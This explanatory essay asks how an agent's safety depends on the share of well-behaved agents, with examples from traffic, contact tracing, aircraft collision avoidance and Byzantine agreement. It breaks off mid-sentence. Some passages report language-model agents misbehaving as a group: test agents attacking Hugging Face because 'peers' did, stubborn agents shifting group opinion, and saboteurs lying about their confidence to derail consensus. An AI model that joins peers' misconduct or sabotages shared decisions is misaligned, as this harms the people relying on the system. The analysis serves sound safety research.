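# How an AI Agent's Safety Depends on the Share of Other Agents That Behave Well

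## What it means for safety to depend on the share of others

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task, such as driving a car or sorting security alerts. Most agents share roads, markets or computer networks with people and other programs, and whether anyone comes to harm depends partly on what those others do. Traffic engineers have studied this dependence for cars with new safety equipment, epidemiologists for vaccines and contact-tracing apps, and game theorists for cooperation. More recently, researchers have begun to study it in groups of language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. All of them study how safety changes with the fraction of the population that behaves well. This question matters for how developers test AI because, as *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), an experiment with groups of language-model agents, notes, most safety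 research still looks at individual models.

### A car that brakes correctly

A car is travelling along a motorway at 130 km/h when a load falls off a lorry ahead. The car brakes as hard as it can, and so does the car behind once its driver reacts. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025) simulated such emergencies in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*. They assumed that a driver with a sensor-based warning system needs about 0.85 seconds to react, a driver without one needs 2.5 seconds, and every car can brake at 9 metres per second squared. Two cars that start at the same speed and brake equally hard cover the same distance while braking, so the gap shrinks by the distance the follower travels before it starts to brake. That is about 31 metres with the warning and 90 metres without it. If the cars were 50 metres apart, only the driver with the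 warning would stop in time.

If the same car is on the same road among distracted drivers, who need at least the full 2.5 seconds, it brakes exactly as before, but the car behind runs into it.

Drivers further up the road who react slowly also increase the danger. A driver who cannot see past the car in front can react only once that car has begun to brake, so the delays add up along the line. On the figures above, a driver with a warning system starts to brake 1.7 seconds after the original emergency if the driver in front also has one, and after 3.35 seconds if not.

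Here, an agent is anything that chooses actions, so human drivers count as well as automated cars. The population is the set of agents that might meet. The share of a kind of agent is the fraction of the population that is of that kind, which traffic engineers call the penetration rate. An agent shows safe conduct when it does not itself cause harm or break its rules. A safe outcome means that no harm occurs, whoever would have caused it. In the example, the braking car shows safe conduct on both roads but gets a safe outcome on only one.

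Judging an agent only by its own conduct seems right for assigning blame, since nobody blames a driver whom another car hits from behind, but it is less help to the passengers or to a regulator who must decide whether to let the car onto the road. An agent's conduct can also change with the agents around it. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, agents had to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Two alerts that they judged alike when alone drew sharply different responses once the agents interacted, before the researchers had added any attacker. In August 2026 OpenAI researchers described an unplanned case in which agents under test had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), quotes one agent's reason for continuing: "peers doing it". Anderson adds that the agents were probably misbehaving somewhat already, which may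 have made them readier to accept the excuse.

The share of well-behaved agents is different from the share of similar agents. A well-behaved agent follows the rules it is supposed to follow, which on the motorway means leaving a proper gap and braking promptly. A similar agent has the same model, training or conventions as the one under study. A careful human driver is well-behaved but not similar to an automated car. If a thousand cars run the same software and it misses a certain kind of obstacle, the cars are similar and will all misbehave when they meet that obstacle. Anderson concludes from the Hugging Face attack that when one instance of a model goes wrong in some situation, other instances are likely to do the same. The share of automated cars, or of copies of one model, therefore measures similarity, and it measures good behaviour only if somebody has shown that those agents behave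 well.

Each claim about well-behaved agents should also state the rules by which an agent counts as well-behaved. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews experiments in which supposedly aligned agents go wrong as a group, and points out that the definition of "aligned" varies between them. One counts an agent as aligned when it follows its own default position, while another uses models trained to follow a written constitution. None establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A group failure in such an experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that truly well-behaved agents would also fail as a group.

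### A strong thesis and a weak one

The claim that an agent's safety depends on the share of other agents that behave well can be read in two ways. The weak thesis is that the agent's safety varies with the share, so the safety curve, which plots some measure of safety against the share, is not flat. The strong thesis is that the agent is safe only when the share exceeds a threshold, at which safety jumps or changes in kind.

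The strong thesis is easy to satisfy if someone chooses a cutoff. On any smoothly rising curve, deciding that anything under 81% safe is unacceptable sets a minimum share. That minimum may be perfectly good policy, but it would move if the tolerance changed. The strong thesis is interesting where the population itself behaves differently above and below some share, whatever anyone's tolerance.

Both theses also assume that the share is the right thing to measure, and sometimes it is not. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal example. It counts a system of agents as unsafe if any agent in it ever asks to run a program from a set of dangerous ones, and an agent as safe in isolation if it never does so when it is the whole system. The proof constructs two numbered series of agents that can send each other messages. Each agent is safe in isolation, yet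 a pair with one agent from each series is unsafe exactly when their numbers match. Every agent therefore passes the individual test, and the danger depends entirely on which two are paired. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) gives a less artificial example. It put seven populations of language models through the same 228 situations under each of five deployment rules. Both the safest rule and the least safe one changed with the population, so the kind of model mattered and no single share would have summarized the results.

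### Four curves for random meetings

When the share matters, a few simple curves cover many cases. Suppose agents meet at random and each behaves well with probability p, independently of the others. The protection is the probability that a meeting goes safely, and it depends on which of the agents in the meeting must behave well.

If only an agent's own behaviour counts, average protection over the population is p, the share that behaves well. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is roughly like this, since the pedestrian's safety depends on the one approaching car. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) estimates the benefit by multiplying the largest possible benefit by the fraction of vehicles with the system and the probability that drivers leave it switched on. The paper assumes this linear relationship rather than measuring it,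 though the assumption is a natural one.

If protection requires both parties to behave well, its probability is p², where p is the share of agents that do. Radio warnings between cars work this way because one car must send the warning and the other must receive it. In simulated emergencies, Lucas-Estañ and colleagues found that the chance of detecting a braking car rose approximately with the square of the share of cars that had radios, but roughly in proportion to the share that had on-board sensors.

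If a meeting between two agents is safe when at least one of them behaves well, it fails only when both behave badly, so protection is 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the share of agents that behave well. For example, two people walking towards each other down a corridor avoid a collision if one of them steps aside. If all n members of a group must behave well, protection is pⁿ, as in a line of cars where any one driver who is slow to brake causes a pile-up.

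| Share p | Own behaviour counts: p | Both must behave: p² | Either suffices: 1 − (1 − p)² | All 20 must behave: p²⁰ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.19 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The same share of one half can therefore give a probability of protection of three quarters or one in a million. In the last column, even a share of 0.99 protects a group of twenty with a probability of only 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, so something goes wrong in nearly one group out of five. The share would have to reach about 0.9995 to raise the group's probability to 0.99.

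Real safeguards often mix these forms. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016), written for a US proposal to require radios in new cars, examines two warning apps that use the radios. Both apps work only if both cars have radios. A crash between cars crossing at a junction is then avoidable if either car has the app, while a left-turn crash is avoidable only if the turning car has it. For 2034, the analysis projected radios in 73.9% of cars and apps in 56.0%. The left-turn app could then act in 41.4% of the relevant crashes (0.560 × 0.739). The junction app could act in 51.4%, which is the share where both cars have radios (54.6%) minus the share where both have radios but neither has the app (3.2%). The junction figure is higher because the app can be in either car.

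All of these are averages over the whole population, and the figures are different for an agent that already behaves well. In this simple model, that agent is fully protected if only its own behaviour counts, or if good behaviour by either party is enough. If both must behave well, its protection is p, the chance that the other one does; if all n must, it is pⁿ⁻¹. So when the population average follows p², the good agent's protection rises in a straight line from zero. That is why NHTSA (2014) expected no immediate safety benefit for the first buyers of car-to-car radios. By contrast, the first buyer of an on-board sensor benefits straight away.

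### A steep slope is not a threshold

p² rises slowly at first and then faster. Increasing the share from 0 to 30% adds 9 percentage points of protection, while increasing it from 70% to 100% adds 51. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) simulated vehicles sharing sensor data and found a curve of this general shape, with much less safety gained from the first half of adoption than from the second. Under p², the first half would provide a quarter of the protection and the second half three quarters. p² has no threshold at which the safeguard starts to work, though the shape of the curve can suggest one.

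There is no share at which p² suddenly jumps. Its slope is 2p, so each added percentage point adds slightly more protection than the one before. Doubling the share quadruples the protection, whether from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. Even p²⁰ rises smoothly, though its graph is very steep near 100%.

NHTSA's projections show no threshold in the radios' safety benefits, although the agency has used the language of thresholds. It wrote that the radios begin to provide safety benefits "only if a significant number of vehicles" have them, and its formal proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), refers to a "critical mass of equipped vehicles". In the projections, the fraction of crashes in which the junction app could act rises from 0.04% in the second year to 26% in the tenth and 82% in the twentieth. A critical mass might exist in the market instead. If manufacturers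 hold back until enough other cars have radios, adoption could stall below some share and take off above it. That would be a threshold in how p changes over time, while the curve from p to safety would stay smooth.

The same confusion arose more publicly over contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many news reports held that an app needed 60% uptake to work. The researchers behind the figure told Quartz, in *Global contact tracing app downloads lag behind effective levels*, that people had misunderstood it, and that apps could reduce the spread of disease at uptake as low as 15%. Oxford University (2020) likewise announced that the apps can save lives at all levels of uptake. A meeting between two people is traceable only if both have the app, so if a share p of people have it, the natural guess is that p² of meetings are traceable. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic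 control through digital contact tracing* (Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues, 2021) modelled such a curve from measurements on a Norwegian app, which detected about 80% of contacts between two phones that ran it. At 60% uptake that gives 0.8 × 0.36, or roughly 30% of all contacts, and at 15% uptake it gives a little under 2%. Two per cent is a small share, but it rises gradually with uptake, and there is no threshold at which tracing starts to work.

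Comparing two safeguards can also produce a number that looks like a threshold. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues report that radios do more good than on-board sensors only when more than 20% of cars have radios. Both curves are smooth at that point. They cross because radio detection is rarer at low shares, but a radio warning can come from several cars ahead.

### Real thresholds and tipping points

Real thresholds exist, and some are designed. Suppose a hundred agents decide by majority vote whether to close a valve, and safety requires closing it. The valve closes if 51 agents behave well but not if only 49 do, so safety depends entirely on whether the share is above half. If the share falls to 49% and then recovers, safety returns. Epidemics have a threshold too, since they shrink once each case causes fewer than one new case on average.

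A tipping point is a more troublesome kind of threshold, past which a population moves by itself to a different stable state. Suppose each of a hundred agents keeps a speed limit as long as more than half of all the agents keep it, and at the start they all do. We then replace them, one at a time, with committed speeders. Committed agents always make the same choice whatever the others do. With 49 committed speeders, the 51 ordinary agents are still a majority and still keep the limit. After one more replacement, only 50 ordinary agents are left, which is not more than half, so they all start to speed.

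Suppose we then replace the committed speeders one by one with ordinary agents. Each new agent sees nobody keeping the limit, so it speeds too. Once the last committed speeder is gone, the population has the same make-up as at the start, but every agent is speeding. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Restoring the old behaviour would take 51 committed agents that always keep the limit. On a p² curve, by contrast, a population that loses ten points of share and regains them ends where it began.

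The two models differ in whether agents respond to one another. In the p² model no agent changes its behaviour, so adding one more good agent can only make a small difference. In the speeding model each change alters what the other agents see, so a small initial change can lead all the others to change too.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) found a sharp jump in a less contrived model. Each agent holds opinion A, opinion B, or both. At every step, a random speaker voices one of its opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both agents drop any other; if not, the listener adds it. Everyone begins with B except a committed minority that always holds A. If B stands for keeping a safety rule and A for breaking it, the rule survives as long as the minority stays below about 10% of the population,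 with at least 65% of all agents holding B alone. When the minority reaches the critical size, the share holding B alone drops abruptly to zero. The population behaves somewhat like a ball resting in a dent on a tilting board. The dent gets shallower as the board tilts, but the ball stays put until, at a particular angle, the dent vanishes and the ball rolls away.

Experiments with language models have also produced tipping points. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that overturning a convention took a committed group of between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the convention.

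### Counting the share

Percentages like these are hard to compare without knowing the size of each population. The 2% in the work of Ashery and colleagues was a single agent in a population of 48. In the model of Xie and colleagues, a finite population always gives way eventually, even when the committed share is below the threshold, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the population. A 5% minority might therefore overturn a small group fairly soon but, for practical purposes, never overturn a very large one.

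An individual agent's safety also depends on how many others it meets. If 99% of possible partners are well-behaved, an agent that meets twenty of them has an 82% chance of meeting only good ones, and an agent that meets a hundred has a 37% chance. Adding more good agents raises their share, but it doesn't remove any bad agents or make them less reckless.

Papers also use different denominators, which can mislead readers who compare their results. Xie and colleagues divide the number of committed agents by the number of all agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language-model agents follow a majority, divides the number of stubborn agents by the number of ordinary ones. In one of its experiments, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and moved the group to a new opinion, where it stayed after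 they had left. The paper's ratio, z, is 35/50, or 0.7, while the stubborn agents' share of the whole group is 35/85, or 41%. The share is z/(1 + z). The difference hardly matters for small minorities, because a ratio of 0.10 is a share of 9%. At higher ratios, such as 0.7, mistaking the ratio for a share can make a minority look like a majority. The ratio can even exceed 1. In another run, the researchers added 225 stubborn agents to the same 50, which is a ratio of 4.5 and a share of 82%.

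The reported adoption rate of a tracing app depends on the denominator. *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development* reports one target for Britain as either 80% of smartphone users or 56% of the population. The rate can also depend on whether it counts installations or phones that appear in contact records. Elmokashfi and colleagues write that 28% of Norwegian adults installed the app, but the phones in their contact records amounted to 12.5% of adults. Where protection is proportional to the square of the share, the relative gap between such figures widens, since 0.28² is about 8% and 0.125² is under 2%.

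### Who meets whom

All the curves above assume that agents meet at random, but real agents cluster. Careful drivers may live in the same suburbs. A company's well-behaved warehouse robots mostly meet one another, so nearly all the agents each robot meets behave well, whatever the share in the city outside. A test inside the warehouse is therefore weak evidence of how safe the robots would be on the street.

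Burgio, Steinegger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of homophily on digital proximity tracing*, cite figures from Switzerland, where about 20% of people used the national tracing app but around 70% of users' contacts did. Their model describes this clustering with one number, α, which is 1 when people mix at random and 0 when users and non-users never meet. If p is the share of people who use the app, users make up 1 − α(1 − p) of a user's contacts and αp of a non-user's. The Swiss figures correspond to an α of 0.375, so users would make up only 7.5% of a non-user's contacts, compared with 20% under random mixing.

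With these values, clustering raises one curve and lowers the other, even though the overall share stays at 20%. Meetings in which both people have the app rise from 4% of the total to 14%, so a safeguard that needs both covers more than three times as many meetings. Meetings in which at least one person has it fall from 36% to 26%, so a safeguard that needs only one covers fewer. The extra protection under the both-must-behave rule goes to app users, and people outside the cluster have even less contact with it than before.

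Whether clustering helps overall can depend on the share itself. Burgio and colleagues assumed that an app user who catches the disease from another user does not pass it on. The disease spread most slowly at an intermediate degree of clustering when uptake was below two thirds, and with full mixing when uptake was higher, because users scattered through the population protected everyone else. *Epidemic Spreading and Digital Contact Tracing* (2021) also found an optimum between random mixing and complete separation.

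Even without clustering, the mix of agents that an agent sees can differ from the mix in the whole population. In experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, models responded to the opinions they saw. The researchers point out that a minority could therefore push a population past its tipping point without growing, if it posts more than its share or a platform's algorithm promotes it.

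## Safety guarantees that assume others keep the rules

Engineers sometimes prove that an agent is safe instead of relying on tests, but if the agent works among other agents, the proof has to assume something about how they behave. This assumption is usually written as part of an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (A, G) which states that the agent satisfies the guarantee G if its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays refunds. The assumption is that a separate policy service supplies valid authorization, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds no more than the authorized limit.

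*A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) treats the contract as the logical statement "A implies G", which is true whenever A is false. So if the policy service sends bad data, the refund agent keeps its contract whatever it does next. A proof of the contract therefore does not establish what happens once A fails, which depends on how the system works.

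Agents' contracts can also depend on one another. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent's contract assumes that all the others meet their obligations, so a single defector removes the basis for everyone else's guarantee. If each of twenty agents independently meets its obligations 95% of the time, a given agent's proof applies only about 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹). The agents may well do no harm the rest of the time, but the proof does not rule harm out.

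### Keeping a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the automated-driving company Mobileye, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a proof of safety because testing would take too long. Showing by driving alone that a car makes a fatal mistake less than once in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the car's software would mean starting again.

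The simplest rule concerns one car following another in a single lane. The follower must leave enough room to stop even if the leader suddenly brakes hard, the follower is speeding up while it reacts, and it then brakes only moderately. The minimum gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v is the follower's speed and w the leader's, ρ is the follower's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least it brakes afterwards, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the leader.

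Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower accelerates at a = 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at b = 4 m/s². It covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 57.8 metres to stop, for a total of 68.2 metres. The leader brakes at B = 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 43.2 metres.

When the gap becomes too small, the follower must respond as the formula assumes, by braking at b or more once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that the follower never hits the leader starts from a safe gap. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and the required response then prevents contact until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over*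 (2023) confirmed with a computer theorem prover that such collisions do not happen. Further rules cover cutting in, right of way and poor visibility, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if all road users follow them there will be no accidents.

If only one car follows the rules, it keeps almost all of its guarantee about the car ahead. The proof needs the leader not to reverse and not to brake harder than B. The leader need not keep a safe gap of its own, and cars further away can do anything. But other cars can still hit the complying car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show a car with others on all sides and point out that nothing it does can ensure that none of them drives into it. In a single lane where a share p of cars keep the rules, a complying car always has the guarantee at its front bumper and has it at its rear bumper with probability p. On a wider road, a driver can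 also cut in so closely that the complying car cannot stop in time and crashes, although under RSS the other driver is to blame.

A small breach of the braking assumption does limited damage. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner. A follower at the minimum gap that reacts in the worst way the rules allow then hits the leader at about 6 m/s. If the follower instead holds its speed during the response time, it stops with 3 metres to spare.

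### When each robot does half the swerving

Under RSS, one car is responsible for avoiding a rear-end collision. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a method for moving robots that Jur van den Berg and colleagues developed around 2010, splits that responsibility equally between two robots. Each robot calculates which relative velocities would bring the two into contact within a set time. On a diagram of velocities, these form a cone with a blunted tip. If the current relative velocity lies inside the cone, the smallest change that avoids the collision is u, the shortest arrow from that velocity to the cone's edge. One robot changes its velocity by u/2 and the other by −u/2, which moves their relative velocity to the edge.

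If the second robot does nothing, the relative velocity moves only halfway to the edge of the cone of velocities that lead to a collision, so it stays inside. For example, when two round robots, each a metre across, approach head-on, their centres must pass at least a metre apart, so each plans to move half a metre to its own right. If one keeps straight on, the centres would pass only half a metre apart, and the robots collide. If one instead swerves half a metre towards the same side of the corridor as the other, it cancels the other's manoeuvre and they meet head-on again.

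The first robot can recover if it has time, because ORCA recalculates continually. At the second calculation it is still half a metre short and makes up half of that, then half of the remainder at the next. After ten rounds the shortfall is about a millimetre, which any sensible safety margin covers. So a passive partner mainly delays the robot, and whether the delay causes a collision depends on how early the robot notices the other one and whether it has room to swerve.

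How two robots split a swerve also determines how their safety depends on p, the share of robots that behave well. If there is time for only one correction and each robot is responsible for half of it, both must do their part, so the chance that a random pair is protected is p². If each robot does the whole swerve, one good robot is enough to avoid a passive one, and the chance rises to 1 − (1 − p)². ORCA already makes robots do the whole swerve around walls, because walls cannot move.

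### Aircraft with and without collision avoidance

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens. If both aircraft have it, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) simulated the same 500,000 encounters with different equipment and pilot behaviour, which provides unusually direct evidence about safety in mixed traffic. Their measure, the risk ratio, is the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. A near collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also give figures from an earlier model of European encounters.

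| Encounter | Risk ratio, US model | Risk ratio, European model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither aircraft has TCAS | 100% | 100% |
| One has it, the other does not | 12.29% | 22.1% |
| Both have it, one pilot ignores it | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| Both have it, both pilots obey | 1.59% | 2.0% |

The first aircraft to carry TCAS therefore removes most of its risk without any help from the others, and their cooperation removes most of what is left. Suppose some aircraft have TCAS and obey it, the rest lack it, and encounters are random. On the US figures, an equipped aircraft's risk ratio falls linearly from 12.3% when no others are equipped to 6.9% when half of all aircraft are and 1.6% when all are. The average risk ratio over all encounters, including those between two unequipped aircraft, is 31.5% when half are equipped and 4.5% when nine tenths are. Both ratios fall gradually as the equipped share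 rises, with no threshold at which the risk suddenly drops.

The European figures are higher partly because more of the aircraft in that model were climbing or descending, which makes their future altitude harder to predict. In the US model, TCAS had a risk ratio of 10.8% against unequipped aircraft in level flight and 16.1% against those climbing or descending.

Cooperative advice can also do harm when only one side follows it. Espindle and colleagues separated near collisions that TCAS failed to prevent from those it caused. When one pilot ignored the advice, near collisions that TCAS failed to prevent rose about fourfold, from 1.28% to 5.34% of the risk without TCAS, and those it caused rose about fourteenfold, from 0.31% to 4.27%. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed a controller's instruction to descend,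 so both aircraft descended and collided. The version of TCAS then in use failed to reverse its advice. Version 7.1 checks whether the other aircraft is complying and can reverse its advice in time if it is not.

### One traitor among three generals

Computers that must agree on a decision face a harder problem, because a faulty one can send different messages to different recipients. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease described this as a commander sending an order to lieutenants when any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must take the same action, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order. A well-behaved agent here follows the agreed procedure for passing on messages and reaching a decision.

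With three generals and one traitor, no procedure works. Suppose Lieutenant 1 is loyal and receives an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports being told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, in which case the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack, or the commander is the traitor and gave them different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. But in the second case Lieutenant 2 is also loyal. He has an order to retreat and a report of an order to attack, so by the same reasoning he must retreat while Lieutenant 1 attacks.

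The result extends to larger groups. If some procedure let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating f of them. A single traitor among the three would control only f of the simulated generals, so the procedure would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with f traitors therefore takes at least 3f + 1 generals, which means fewer than a third may be traitors.

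A commander and three lieutenants can tolerate one traitor among them. Each lieutenant passes the order he received from the commander to the other two, then follows the majority of the three values he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same three values, so they make the same choice.

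The bound depends on what kind of message the generals can send. If they sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, Lieutenant 2 cannot invent an order to retreat, and a commander who sends conflicting orders leaves signed proof of it. Lamport and colleagues show that the problem can then be solved for any number of traitors. If faulty members merely stop working, 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f failures, so just under half may fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies this weaker condition to language models by treating their errors as failures without malice and taking a majority vote. That is reasonable if no more than f members err on the same question, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

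### Language-model teams with faulty members

In tests, language-model agents often failed to agree even when the share of faulty agents was well below the one-third bound. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent gained from the choice of any particular number. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger of two Qwen models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Merely mentioning in the prompt that saboteurs might be present lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

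Adding one saboteur to eight honest agents made the success rate collapse, although one in nine is far below one third. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad value. Whether that counts as safe depends on the task, since a group that never agrees to close a valve may be as dangerous as one that votes to leave it open. The saboteurs had to send everyone the same message, so they could not use the attack behind the one-third bound, which is to send different messages to different agents. The failures therefore reflect poor coordination among the honest agents and are little evidence about the bound.

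In a similar experiment, a simple filter helped agents agree despite saboteurs. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used fifteen honest agents running a small Llama model. The bound allows up to seven saboteurs in this group. In one set of ten trials per condition, the honest agents agreed seven times with no saboteurs, once with two and three times with four. The researchers then removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw the list, as many from each end as there were saboteurs. With the filter, the agents agreed in all ten trials with two saboteurs and in all ten with four.

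The filter kept working with more than seven saboteurs. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that, for any procedure, some adversary can defeat it past the bound. These saboteurs pushed towards extreme values, which the filter discards. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler saboteur could propose values inside the honest range.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a bolder claim in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reporting that language-model teams worked even when six of their seven members were malicious. The evidence is weak. Each task had ten questions, chosen so that strong models would do well and weak ones badly, and weak models played the malicious agents. In the first experiment on school mathematics, the agents averaged over 60% correct before exchanging any messages. One honest agent in seven could account for only 14%, so many of the supposedly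 malicious agents were giving right answers. In later tests, only the honest agent started out right, and the team still recovered by giving more weight to confident agents. The best results in those tests required access to every member's internal activity to measure its confidence.

When agents report their own confidence, a saboteur can lie about how confident it is. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, grouped four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with three adversaries that always claimed full confidence. On problems from a mathematics competition, the majority of the honest agents were right 10% of the time when answers were weighted by reported confidence. The figure was 93.3% with the researchers' own method, in which each agent scores the answers it receives and discards up to three that score worse than its own.

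Three adversaries in seven is 43%, well above a third, but this result again does not contradict the theorem. The theorem assumes a lieutenant cannot check an order, whereas an agent can check a proposed answer to a mathematics problem. The honest agents had also solved every problem correctly before any discussion, so even with the better method they did slightly worse than they would have alone. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, in which the adversaries repeated a weaker model's wrong answers.

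How much faulty agents harm a team depends on how the team is organized, as well as on their share of its members. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) cites an experiment in which faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5% in a hierarchical team and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures.

### Gradual and exact limits

The guarantees for cars, robots and aircraft weaken gradually as the share of compliant agents falls. Each guarantee covers one encounter at a time, so an additional defector undermines it only in the encounters that defector takes part in. Byzantine agreement protects a whole group against the worst its faulty members could do, and its limit is exact: a group needs at least seven members to be sure of tolerating two faulty ones. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), the limit is one half, because the method of combining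 scores needs most of the scoring agents to be honest. Contracts in which each agent's guarantee assumes that all the others keep theirs are the extreme case, because a single defector breaks that assumption.

If groups form at random, an exact limit on the share of faulty agents in a group becomes a probability that changes smoothly with their share of the population. If 20% of all agents are faulty, a random group of four stays within the one-third limit, with at most one faulty member, 82% of the time. A random group of a hundred has at most 33 faulty members more than 99.9% of the time. If 40% of all agents are faulty, these figures fall to 48% for groups of four and about 9% for groups of a hundred. For large groups, the probability drops sharply around a faulty share of one third, because the share in each group is close to the share in the population. Adding members therefore makes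 a group more likely to stay within the limit when the population's faulty share is below one third, and less likely when it is above.

Beyond the limit, the guarantee no longer holds, but agents may still often agree. Anand and Pappas also tested a network in which each agent heard from only some of the others. Theory guaranteed success there with up to four saboteurs. Agreement was frequent up to that number and declined beyond it.

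### Assuming the worst of everyone

A designer might be able to remove a component's dependence on other agents by assuming less about them. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains that for any component and safety property, there is a weakest assumption under which the component satisfies the property. If that assumption places no requirements on the other agents, the component is safe whatever share of them behaves well.

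RSS allows this for the car ahead. If the follower assumes no limit on how hard the leader may brake, it must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the earlier example grows from 43 to 68 metres. With cars 5 metres long at the minimum gap, a lane would carry just under 1,000 cars an hour instead of about 1,500. A car that changed lanes with the same caution would have to wait for a gap so large that no other driver had to adjust, which in heavy traffic may never come. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values for what drivers may assume.

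However cautious a driver is towards the car ahead, the car behind can still hit them. They would have to stay parked to avoid ever having other cars around them. A rule could require drivers to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, but this would sometimes conflict with the need to brake for the car in front.

If two cooperative robots each take on the whole swerve, both move a full metre and pass with twice the necessary distance between their centres, which may be impossible in a narrow corridor. They can also start to oscillate. Each detects that the other has moved away and turns back towards its goal, which puts them on a collision course again, so both swerve once more.

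A collision avoidance system can depend less on the other pilot's obedience without giving more instructions. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared TCAS 7.1 with a newer system, ACAS Xa, in simulations. ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer when all pilots obeyed and about 47% safer when one did not, and it gave about 60% fewer instructions. However, it performed slightly worse when both aircraft were equipped and flying between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, and it issued instructions in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists both systems as meeting the current European mandate.

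In Anand and Pappas's experiments, overestimating the number of saboteurs also did little harm. With the filter set for six saboteurs, the agents agreed in every trial, whether there were four, two or none. But it made no difference to these agents which number they agreed on. In tasks where an unusual proposal might be correct, discarding the extremes could remove the right answer.

Worst-case design can thus make an agent's own conduct independent of the share of well-behaved agents, but some outcomes still depend on what others do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which deals with agents that provably stay within the terms of a contract, gives the example of a payment recorded as within budget. The record is correct and the agent has complied, but the service it paid may still have charged additional fees.

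## Herd immunity: how protected agents shield the others

A car that keeps a very cautious distance mainly protects the people inside it, but a vaccine can also protect people who never had it, because someone who cannot catch a disease cannot pass it on. When enough people are immune, the disease dies out even though many others could still catch it. Epidemiologists call this herd immunity, and it is the best-known case in which safety depends on whether the protected share of a population reaches a threshold.

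### The share at which an epidemic shrinks

Suppose each person with a disease infects three others on average when nobody is immune. This average is the basic reproduction number, R0. One case leads to 3, then 9, then 27. If a share p of the population is immune and people meet at random, the same share of would-be infections fail, so each case causes R0(1 − p) new ones. The epidemic shrinks if that number is below one, which means

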